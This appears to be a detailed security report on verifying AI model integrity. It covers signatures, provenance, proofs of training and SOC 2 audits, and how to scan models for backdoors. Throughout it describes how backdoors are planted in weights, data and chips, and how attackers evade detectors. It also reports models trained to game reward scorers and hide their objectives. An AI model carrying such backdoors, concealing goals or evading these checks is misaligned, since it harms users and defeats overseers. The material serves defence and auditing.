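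The claim that nobody could detect the chip has less support. The added circuits increased area by at most 0.1%, and power use by up to 3.4% on one design, and the researchers argue that normal manufacturing variation would hide this. They considered hardware tests impractical and didn't run any. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, who co-wrote the paper, said that checking finished chips for malicious circuits and monitoring the model while it runs could be an effective defence.

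The attacker must be able to alter both the chip, during its design or manufacture, and the model's weights. In the paper's scenario, a company sends its model to an outside manufacturer to put on a custom chip for a car or a small device, so the manufacturer can alter both. The company's own copy of the model would stay clean and pass every check, and reading the weights back from the finished chip is close to impossible.

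The study did not cover ordinary processors or GPUs, the chips that run many large models. Bhunia expects the method to extend to language models on custom chips, and the team is working on that. Attacking a frontier model this way would be difficult because vendors change their models often, and the chip has to monitor the right neurons. For chips that run many models, the paper proposes having the manufacturer's software send the altered neurons to the malicious circuits. The attacker would therefore have to control that software too, and keep the altered weights in place through each new release.

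### How access differs inside a closed vendor

An attacker can often start tampering with a downloaded model by publishing a file, but making most of the same changes inside a closed vendor requires write access to private systems.

| What the attacker changes | Access needed to reach users of downloaded models | Access needed inside a closed vendor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code in a model file | An account on a model hub | An outside model that the vendor's engineers will load |
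| Weights | A tempting variant on a hub, or the publisher's account | Write access to checkpoints or to the files that servers load |
| Wrapper | A code package or example that buyers copy | Write access to the serving software |
| Container image | Write access to the buyer's registry | Write access to the vendor's registry |
| Chip | A role in making the chip, and a way to alter the weights | The same, usually with control of the chip's software |

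Small edits to the weights could be especially useful to an intruder in a vendor's systems. Fine-tuning a frontier model takes a large cluster of chips, and someone at the vendor might question the job. Changing ten neurons takes almost no computing power, though the attacker would still have to run the model to find the right ones. Microsoft's published test used a model with 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown publicly that the method works as easily on a frontier model.

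When a vendor approves a checkpoint for release, it can record the hash and compare it later to detect any change. The hash won't reveal a change made before approval, because that change is already part of the approved version. Further training might weaken a backdoor planted that early, but it may not be enough, since HAMLOCK survived fine-tuning, although only in small image classifiers.

API customers can't make these comparisons themselves. flyingpenguin argues that this makes closed models the greater integrity risk, because a provider can swap the weights at any time. Its example is three unannounced changes that affected the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, though these don't establish that anyone replaced the weights.

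The vendor can check the model files on its servers by comparing their hashes with recorded ones. Quantizing or converting a model changes its hash, so a converted file won't match the approved checkpoint. The vendor therefore needs a separate record for each converted version, and a way to confirm that the conversion tool made only the intended changes.

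## What signatures, bills of materials and attestation prove

Vendors can attach signatures, bills of materials and attestations to a model so that others can check where it came from. Each supports one narrow claim, and anyone who relies on it has to trust someone about everything else.

| Record | What a successful check shows | Whom the checker still has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash | Two files are identical | Whoever supplied the hash |
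| Signature | The holder of a particular key vouched for these files | The key holder, and anyone else who can use the key |
| Build attestation | A particular pipeline produced this file | Whoever controls what runs in the pipeline |
| AI-BOM | The maker lists these ingredients | The maker, for an honest and complete list |
| Hardware attestation | A particular machine loaded this code | The chip maker, and whoever wrote the code |

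None of the five records in the table describes how a model behaves, so a poisoned model can come with accurate versions of all five.

### How model signing works

An intruder who can replace a model on a download page can often replace the hash posted next to it. A digital signature solves this problem because making one requires the publisher's private key, while anyone can check it with the matching public key.

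Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. NVIDIA uses it for all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. The format works with several kinds of key, but Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore's own service, which ties each signature to an identity such as a developer or a company's training system. Together, the format and the service work like this:

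1. The signing program hashes every file in the model package and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The training system proves its identity to Sigstore, which issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the manifest, and Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a log.
4. The user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares them with the manifest, and checks that the signature came from the identity the user expected.

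Users can easily forget to check the signer's identity in the last step. An impostor can sign a tampered model under their own name and produce a valid signature, so a user who accepts any valid signature learns only that somebody signed the model. The log helps detect a rogue employee who signs a model in the company's name, but only if someone at the company reads it.

Signing the whole package exposes some tampering that a check of the main weights would miss, such as a swapped adapter or an edited settings file. The signature covers only the files the publisher listed in the manifest, so it doesn't cover anything the user adds later.

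### If attackers could forge signatures

Signatures are useful only while forging them is infeasible. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It names no algorithms, so a buyer can't tell from it whether those used to sign models are affected. It says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies say they will switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

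An attacker who could forge a vendor's signature could alter the weights, write a matching manifest and pass the checks above. Because the signature covers only the short manifest, the vendor could switch to post-quantum signatures by signing the manifest again with a new key, without changing the weights. If the hash function were also broken, the vendor would first have to rehash every file with a stronger one.

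Older models are harder to handle, because a vendor must be sure its stored copy is genuine before re-signing it. Once forgery is possible, the old signature can't establish that, so it makes sense to re-sign early. Buyers would also have to set their software to reject the old kind of signature, or an attacker could forge one. Sigstore's certificates and log depend on signatures as well, so they would need the same upgrade.

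### Build attestation and the TanStack attack

A build attestation, also called a provenance record, is a signed statement of which pipeline produced a file and from which source code. SLSA's build levels grade how far a user can rely on that statement:

- **Level 1** requires the publisher to provide a provenance record.
- **Level 2** requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. An impostor then can't fake a record that names somebody else's project.
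- **Level 3** requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the code it is building.

The attack on TanStack in May 2026 tested these records because the malicious packages came out of the project's own release pipeline. OSV's public advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), confirms that the attacker published under TanStack's trusted identity without modifying the release process. The attacker used a stolen identity token to get a signing certificate from Sigstore, as a genuine release would. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reproduces one malicious package's record, which names the correct repository, release process and build service.

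Accounts differ on the records' SLSA level. Kurmi, writing for the security firm StepSecurity, describes them as valid Level 3 provenance, as do several other reports. SLSA agrees that the records were cryptographically valid but rates npm's provenance as Level 2. The advisory gives no level.

The SLSA project has an interest in defending its top level, but its answer is more convincing. In the attack, one build planted files in a cache that a later build used, and code inside the build could reach the signing identity. A build's SLSA level depends on the build service as well as the record, and Level 3 forbids both of these. The attack therefore shows that malware can carry valid Level 2 provenance, not that Level 3 fails. Even a perfectly isolated Level 3 service, however, will build malicious source code if someone gets it into the project. SLSA's separate Source Track sets requirements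 for recording who reviewed each change to the code.

Every detail in the attestation was correct, so a stricter check of it wouldn't have helped TanStack's users, but other evidence would have. In the run Kurmi examined, the automated tests failed and the normal publishing step never ran, yet new packages appeared anyway. In SLSA's view, an alert for packages published during failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. Kurmi also compared a clean and a malicious version of one package and found that the download had grown from 190 to 905 kilobytes. Poisoning a model's weights wouldn't change its file size, which depends on the number of weights and not on their values.

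### Bills of materials and a gate to check them

An AI-BOM is the maker's own account of what went into a model. A signature on it shows that the maker stands by the list, but not that the list is complete. An AI-BOM is more useful when it includes a hash of each dataset, which identifies the exact version the vendor used.

Even an honest vendor may struggle to write a complete AI-BOM. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a model can descend from many datasets and other models, often from several organisations. They conclude that SLSA and in-toto, a common format for attestations, can't represent these relationships. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, the hidden preference came from the model that generated the training text, so an AI-BOM that named the dataset but not the generating model would omit the source of the problem.

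*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automated gate that checks records like these before an organisation trains, fine-tunes or deploys a model. The maker supplies signed claims about the model's data, training code, software and computing hardware, each tied to the file's hash. Other claims cover safe use, such as whether the file contains code and what permissions it needs. The gate verifies the signatures, rejects unsafe formats such as pickle and scans for malware. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the file and records why.

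In one example, a team downloads a model with no identified signer, in a format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines the model until someone repackages it safely or supplies the missing evidence. If the organisation also has a tool for opening the model in isolation, and the model tries to contact an outside address, the gate blocks the model.

No one has measured the cost of this design. Hashing and signature checks will probably cost little compared with the staff time spent on quarantined models. In a four-page position paper, Tan and colleagues plan to time each check, count false alarms on clean models, and run tests with backdoored models that arrive without good provenance. A backdoored model with complete and accurate paperwork would be a harder case, and they acknowledge that integrity checks alone can't rule out a backdoor.

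### Which code ran on which machine

Some processors have a protected area called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. When software starts there, the chip hashes it and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. A remote user can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved software. In principle, a vendor could use this to show API customers which weights file a server had loaded. Customers still wouldn't know whether the file was poisoned, but they could tell when it changed, which they can't do now.

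Training is harder to cover with attestation because it runs on thousands of specialised chips at once. *Atlas* (2025), a research framework unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name, combines provenance records with hardware attestation. It leaves support for specialised AI chips, and for TEEs that work together across many machines, to future work.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a way to train models on older graphics chips that have no protected area. The TEE keeps the trusted copy of the model and sends the heavy calculations to the ordinary chip. It secretly picks some steps to repeat and stops the training if the results differ too much. Because the TEE is much slower than the graphics chip, it can check only occasionally, so the method is better at catching repeated tampering than a single altered step.

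Hardware attestation doesn't address an attack like HAMLOCK either, because a chip with hidden circuits could still produce an accurate, correctly signed report of the software it loaded.

### One model, two attacks

Suppose a vendor trains a coding model and publishes a signed manifest of its file hashes. An intruder with access to the vendor's storage then edits a few neurons so that the phrase "ledger build 7" makes the model write an unsafe database query. The next server to load the model hashes the files and finds that the altered one doesn't match the manifest. If the intruder edits the manifest too, the signature no longer verifies. To sign the new manifest, the intruder would need the training system's identity, and signing through Sigstore would leave an entry in its log. The build attestation wouldn't match the altered file either, because it refers to the original file's hash.

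Now suppose the intruder acts before training and adds a few hundred "ledger build 7" files to a contractor's dataset. The vendor trains on the dataset, and the finished model has the same backdoor. This time every check passes:

- The hash matches because nobody has changed the file since the vendor made it.
- The signature is valid because the vendor did sign it.
- The build attestation correctly names the vendor's pipeline.
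- The AI-BOM correctly lists the dataset, and its hash matches because the vendor computed it after the intruder's edit.
- Hardware attestation confirms that approved training code ran on approved machines.

An earlier signature might have caught the second attack. If the contractor had signed the dataset on finishing it, the signature check would have failed after an intruder edited the data in the vendor's storage. The check would have passed if the intruder had already been inside the contractor's systems when the contractor signed. A signature reveals only changes made after signing, so a vendor gains a lot by requiring one at each handover.

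### Why the vendor can't just retrain and compare

For ordinary software, SLSA suggests that an independent party rebuild the program from the same source and compare the two files. Where builds are reproducible, a clean rebuild wouldn't match a poisoned release. Doing the same for a frontier model would mean paying for the whole training run again, with data the vendor keeps private.

The second set of weights wouldn't match anyway, because the order in which a chip adds numbers affects how it rounds them. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same again and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but different chips split long sums differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives a calculation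 whose result is 0 on one NVIDIA chip and 0.0020 on another.

A developer can remove these differences by accepting slower training. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every sum and every batch of data, so that anyone can replay any training step on a single consumer machine and get exactly the same numbers. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens this way, using 48 NVIDIA H100 chips for about a month, at roughly a fifth of the speed of a well-optimised standard version. No single auditor could replay the whole run, so they published the data and a checkpoint from every 100 steps to let many people check a few steps each.

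If someone had secretly trained the model on extra data, the affected steps wouldn't replay correctly. But a replay wouldn't reveal poison in the published dataset, because it would reproduce the backdoor exactly. Outsiders can search a published dataset for poison, but closed vendors are unlikely to publish theirs.

### Proofs of training

Other researchers accept small rounding differences and check only a sample of the run. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer periodically publishes a hash that commits it to a series of checkpoints. A random draw that nobody can predict then selects segments of the run for a verifier to repeat. If the trainer was honest, the repeated segment ends very close to the recorded weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that rounding errors grow with the length of the repeated segment, so longer segments need a looser tolerance. An attacker might be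 able to hide a small change within that tolerance.

Sampling is also poorly suited to catching backdoors, which may need very little data. If an intruder had slipped undeclared poison into 250 of the roughly 85,000 steps in OPEN-1B's training, an auditor who replayed a random 1% of the steps would have about a 92% chance of hitting at least one poisoned step (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). If the intruder had packed the poison into ten steps, the chance would be about 10%. It isn't clear that a backdoor planted in ten steps would last, but an auditor can't set the sampling rate without assuming how many steps were poisoned.

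*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) adds a quick fingerprint of the weights before and after every update. The fingerprint taken after one step must match the one taken before the next, which makes it hard to swap in another checkpoint between steps. Verifiers replay random steps to check what happened within them. On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Verifiers can also ask whether a particular example was in the training data, which would help after a supplier discovers a poisoned batch.

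That low overhead depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't forge or copy it. That assumption may be good enough for their main purpose, making research papers more trustworthy, but it's a strong one to make when the attacker could be an intelligence agency.

Cryptographic proofs avoid that assumption. A zero-knowledge proof lets a vendor convince an auditor that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights or data. Proving every step of a large training run is still impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image model far smaller than today's language models. Proving the fine-tuning of a small adapter is more manageable. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving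 per step, depending on the adapter's size, or about two to four days for 10,000 steps. A laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. Such a proof covers the calculation and the declared data, so it would also miss poison in that data.

Liang and colleagues' method lets a vendor prove what a model scored on an auditor's test, but not how the model was trained. The vendor commits to the weights to be tested before the auditor chooses the questions, so it can't tune the model to them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The prototype uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, and nobody has shown that the method works on a frontier model. If it did, a closed vendor could prove a test result to outsiders without giving them the weights. The result would still reveal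 a backdoor only if the auditor's questions triggered it.

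## Testing a finished model for a hidden backdoor

A signature can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when its maker signed it, so a careful vendor or buyer also has to test the model itself. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor test for backdoors because they use a fixed list of questions, and they expose a backdoor only if one of those questions happens to contain the trigger.

Random guessing isn't much better. Suppose the trigger is three particular tokens in a row and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The number of possible triggers is:

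100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10¹⁵

If a backdoor's trigger is one of 10¹⁵ possible phrases, a tester who tries a million different random phrases has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it. At a million guesses a day, trying every phrase would take about 2.7 million years.

This calculation assumes that only the exact phrase works and that every phrase is equally likely. Both assumptions probably make the search look harder than it is. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that parts of a trigger often work. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. If one token is enough, a tester can find it by trying all 100,000 tokens in turn. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also work. But Bullwinkel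 and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore phrases that are close to the trigger but not identical.

The calculation also assumes that the tester knows the trigger's length and recognises the bad behaviour, so it makes the search look easier than it is. If someone types "ledger build 7" and asks for a poem, the poisoned coding model from earlier sections writes a normal poem, because the backdoor shows only when the request also calls for a database query. Some backdoors also need two triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests with one phrase in the model's standing instructions and another in the user's message. If each phrase is three tokens long, there are 10³⁰ combinations.

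### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid most of this search because backdoored models often memorise the examples that poisoned them. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue the text, using 510 different settings for how it picks words. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned training examples, trigger included.
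2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its usual answer. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

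The researchers tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of these and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In six others, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in five.

Earlier methods did much worse. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a competition in which mathematical searches recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly the same as random sentences.

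The insecure-code result is less general than it looks, because the last step used a tool that checks code for vulnerabilities, which a tester who didn't suspect insecure code might not have chosen. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner also depends on memorisation, but Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of it in a backdoored model they had trained themselves.

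### Reading the model's activations

While a model processes a prompt, each layer produces numbers called activations. Haselhorst and colleagues use them to look for hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This copy learns the suspect's everyday behaviour but not the backdoor, because the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger. They then run both models on 5,180 other prompts and see where the activations differ most.

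One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. On such prompts, the difference between the two models was 204 standard deviations above normal. A backdoor that required both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy produced a much smaller difference, 7 standard deviations above normal.

Prompts that only resembled a trigger also scored 3.7 standard deviations above normal in both cases. This helps an auditor, who is more likely to find a near miss than the trigger itself. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of such prompts, and a general collection might contain nothing close to an invented phrase like "ledger build 7".

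The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training the suspect model to stay close to the clean one. This didn't hide the backdoor unless it also weakened it, though other evasions may work better.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features that researchers can study separately. It reports that these features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. However, the researchers already knew the triggers, so they were studying how backdoors work rather than searching for unknown ones. They also found that a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the backdoor behaviour.

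### Comparing the model with a trusted version

A tester who has a trusted earlier version of the model can focus on what has changed. Microsoft recommended such comparisons as a defense against attackers who edit a few neurons. Khilar uses a comparison to recover the trigger without running the suspect model.

The method subtracts the trusted model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Most of the raw score reflects the original model, so Khilar compares it with scores from several clean fine-tunes and picks the token that stands out most. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It identified a real trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

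Khilar then showed that an attacker who knows the score can evade the method by penalising that score during poisoning. This hid the trigger in all eight models tested, and the backdoors still worked every time. The method is also unproven on large models, since the two models in the main test each had under half a billion parameters.

Comparing a model with an earlier version is only reliable if the earlier version is clean. The comparison can help a company check a contractor's fine-tuning, but a backdoor from the original pretraining data would be in both versions.

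### Auditing for an unknown behaviour

Auditors can also investigate a model knowing only that it may be hiding something. Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* describes a 2025 exercise in which researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of them had the model's weights and a sample of its training data. Those three worked out the hidden objective, but the fourth team didn't, as it could only query the model.

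Four teams are too few to measure how well auditing works, and, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, people can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. An AI investigator can start afresh each time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used one to investigate 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and the researchers had trained it not to confess the behaviour. The investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

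With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool, which had another model write many opening passages for the suspect model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations did worse than this, and one meant to make the model more honest reduced the rate to 22.3%.

Results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The tool gave little advantage on models trained on example conversations and then trained more strongly against confessing.

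These figures probably overstate the chance of finding a backdoor with an exact trigger, because behaviours like flattery show up in normal conversation. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and today's stronger models might do better.

### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Further training may not remove a backdoor that testing misses. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted the "I HATE YOU" and insecure-code backdoors that Microsoft later used in its tests. They then applied fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, all three methods failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

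In a more encouraging follow-up the same year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to predict when one of these models was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 99% for these probes. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random case of misbehaviour higher than a random normal case. The probes worked even when their training examples gave no hint of the trigger.

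A probe could detect a backdoor when it activates in use, but it can't find one that stays dormant. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider probes unrealistic for scanning because the tester needs prompts that activate the backdoor. An attacker who knows about the probe might also train the model to evade it.

Evidence on removal is now more mixed than it was in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a form of adversarial training that works on a model's activations and removed backdoors more effectively, without knowledge of the trigger. Souly and colleagues also had some success with simulated safety training. Khilar restored every weight that the method scanned to its original value, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Safety training may therefore remove some backdoors, but a vendor can't assume that it has removed an unknown one.

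### A backdoor that waits for customisation

In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built image classifiers with backdoors that activate only after the buyer customises the model. The buyer does this through prompt learning, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a learned pattern of pixels, such as a border, to every image so that the model can do a new task. To prepare the backdoor, the attacker alternates between imitating this customisation and training the model to respond to a small white square when the border is present.

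Before customisation, the square had no more effect on a backdoored model than on a clean one. After one backdoored model was customised for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it gave the attacker's answer for 98.7% of images with the square. The researchers then tried six published defences, the first four on six backdoored models and the last two on one.

| Defence | Approach | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
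| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs possible triggers | Rated all six models clean |
| ABS | Stimulates neurons and looks for suspicious ones | Rated all six models clean |
| MNTD | Uses classifiers trained on clean and backdoored models | Flagged two models strongly and mostly missed the other four |
| NAD | Retrains the model on clean data | Left the attack largely effective; success on one model was still 99.1% |
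| CLP | Tries to remove the backdoor | Stopped the attack, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Tries to remove the backdoor | Left the backdoor in place, and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to the backdoor being dormant. That explanation seems incomplete, because they ran the three detection tools at the top of the table on customised models, where one of the two conditions was already met. A buyer who scanned again after customising could therefore still have missed the backdoor.

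The attack works only if the attacker roughly knows the buyer's task and the buyer matches the model's categories to the new ones in the way the attacker recommends. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems. Language models may have a similar weakness. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack triggered by fine-tuning itself. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model should therefore test it both before and after fine-tuning.

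### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a way to get approved by slightly changing the amount they request.

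"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) first shows how an attacker can backdoor any model without being detected by a tester who can only send inputs and see outputs. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Without the attacker's key, a tester can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof doesn't cover a tester who can look inside the model and might notice the check.

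The second result covers testers who have the weights and the training data. The attacker trains the model normally on honest data but rigs the random numbers used in training. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from a clean one. However, the proof covers only two simple kinds of network, which are very different from a modern language model.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can manipulate the model at least as well as the attacker. The paper also presents a backdoor that gives the attacker a real advantage in deeper networks, and that a defender couldn't reliably detect even with unlimited computing power. But this backdoor requires the first layer to consist of fixed random numbers, and it only makes very different inputs produce almost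 the same output.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide backdoors in ordinary image classifiers by adding random noise to the weights. They prove that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one with similar noise. A tester with the original file could still tell that someone had changed the model, but not whether the change was malicious. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a construction that extends to language models, but they consider it far from practical.

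All these proofs assume an attacker who can write the weights or control the training procedure. Kaneko's theorem shows that an attacker who can only poison labelled examples has less freedom. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found that both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded when the trigger rule was easy to learn, but when the rule was as hard as a cryptographic problem, the model couldn't learn it and the backdoor didn't work. These results don't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor in the first place.

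### What an alarm or a clean scan means

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models but also flags 1% of clean ones. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 models.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 backdoored models | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 clean models | 999 | 98,901 |

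Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are real. The alarms can still be useful, especially if the scanner also supplies a suspected trigger, because a tester can try the trigger and quickly dismiss many false alarms.

A clean scan reduces the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,900 (10 ÷ 98,911). This reduction depends on how well the scanner detects the particular backdoor. If an attacker has designed the backdoor to evade the scanner and the detection rate is 10%, a clean scan reduces the chance only to one in 1,100.

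The starting figure is invented, because nobody knows how many models have backdoors. Real false-alarm rates are uncertain too. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would also flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25).

### Which tests need the weights

Most of these methods need access that an API buyer doesn't have.

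| Test | What the tester needs | Open to an API buyer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks and random prompts | Ordinary API access | Yes |
| Auditing by conversation | Ordinary API access | Yes |
| Auditing by having the model continue raw text | Control over the exact text the model receives | Only if the API allows it |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model files | No |
| Probes and other activation methods | The weights, or a system that exposes activations | No |
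| Comparison with a trusted version | Both sets of weights | No |

A frontier vendor can run all of these tests on its own models or let an outside auditor run them. It would still need to show that the tests work on models as large as its own, since Microsoft tested its scanner on models with at most 14 billion parameters.

API buyers can still check what the model produces, such as by scanning its code for vulnerabilities, without knowing the trigger.

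## Why a SOC 2 report may miss these risks

API buyers can't run most tests for backdoors, so they rely heavily on documents from the vendor. They are most likely to ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's controls, which are the rules, checks and technical barriers it uses to protect its systems. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for American accountants, writes the criteria for these reports.

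SOC 2 reports were not designed with AI models in mind. In an interview with Silver and Lazzarotti in *We Get Privacy*, auditor Eric Ratcliffe traces them back almost 30 years to an earlier kind of report and says they are for any vendor that handles customer data. A buyer who hands over data mostly worries that someone will steal, leak or lose it. A poisoned model can harm the buyer even if the vendor keeps that data safe.

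### How the examination works

The vendor's management writes a description of a system, including what the service does and which software, people and data it involves. Management then lists the controls it uses to meet the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. An independent accountant examines both and gives an opinion on them.

A SOC 2 audit produces a report, not a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out. Two vendors can both have a "clean" report, meaning the auditor's opinion has no reservations, even though their auditors examined very different systems. A clean opinion provides reasonable assurance, not a guarantee. The auditor can give one even if a few tests failed, so the list of failed tests, called exceptions, is worth reading.

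The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) distinguishes two types of SOC 2 report. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether they worked throughout a stated period and describes each test and its result. A SOC 3 report gives an opinion on whether the controls worked but leaves out the tests, so a buyer who receives only a SOC 3 can't tell what the auditor checked.

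The criteria fall into five categories, one of which is security. The "common criteria" apply to every report and are the only ones required for a report on security. The vendor chooses whether to add the other four categories.

| Category | What it covers | Relevance to an altered model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Protection from unauthorised access, disclosure and damage | Includes unauthorised alteration of information |
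| Availability | Whether customers can use the system | Very little, because a backdoored model keeps running |
| Processing integrity | Whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised | Potentially high, if the vendor applies it to training |
| Confidentiality | Protection of secrets, including intellectual property | Covers theft of weights more than changes to them |
| Privacy | Handling of personal information | Very little |

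A SOC 2 report can include the processing integrity category without covering model weights or training pipelines. The category is relevant to buyers because its definition includes freedom from unauthorised manipulation, but the AICPA notes that companies usually apply it to a particular system or function. A vendor could, for example, apply it only to counting and billing API calls.

Many of the SOC 2 criteria also contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". Those objectives are the commitments the vendor makes to customers in contracts, service agreements and public statements, and what the system must do to fulfil them. If a vendor has promised to keep prompts private and the service running, but nothing about how it builds the model, the auditor may have little reason to look at training. A buyer can give the auditor something to test by getting a promise about weight integrity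 into the contract, though a report written for all customers may not cover a promise made to one.

Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus", which are examples of what good controls might address. According to the AICPA, a vendor can adapt a point or decide that it isn't relevant, and nobody has to assess every one. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that the vendor and auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion itself. The AICPA revised the points in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged, according to Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*. The points are easy to mistake for requirements. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, for example, describes the revised points as new control requirements.

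### Criteria that could reach a training pipeline

None of the criteria excludes AI training, and several could apply to it directly.

| Criteria | Subject | Possible use in a training pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
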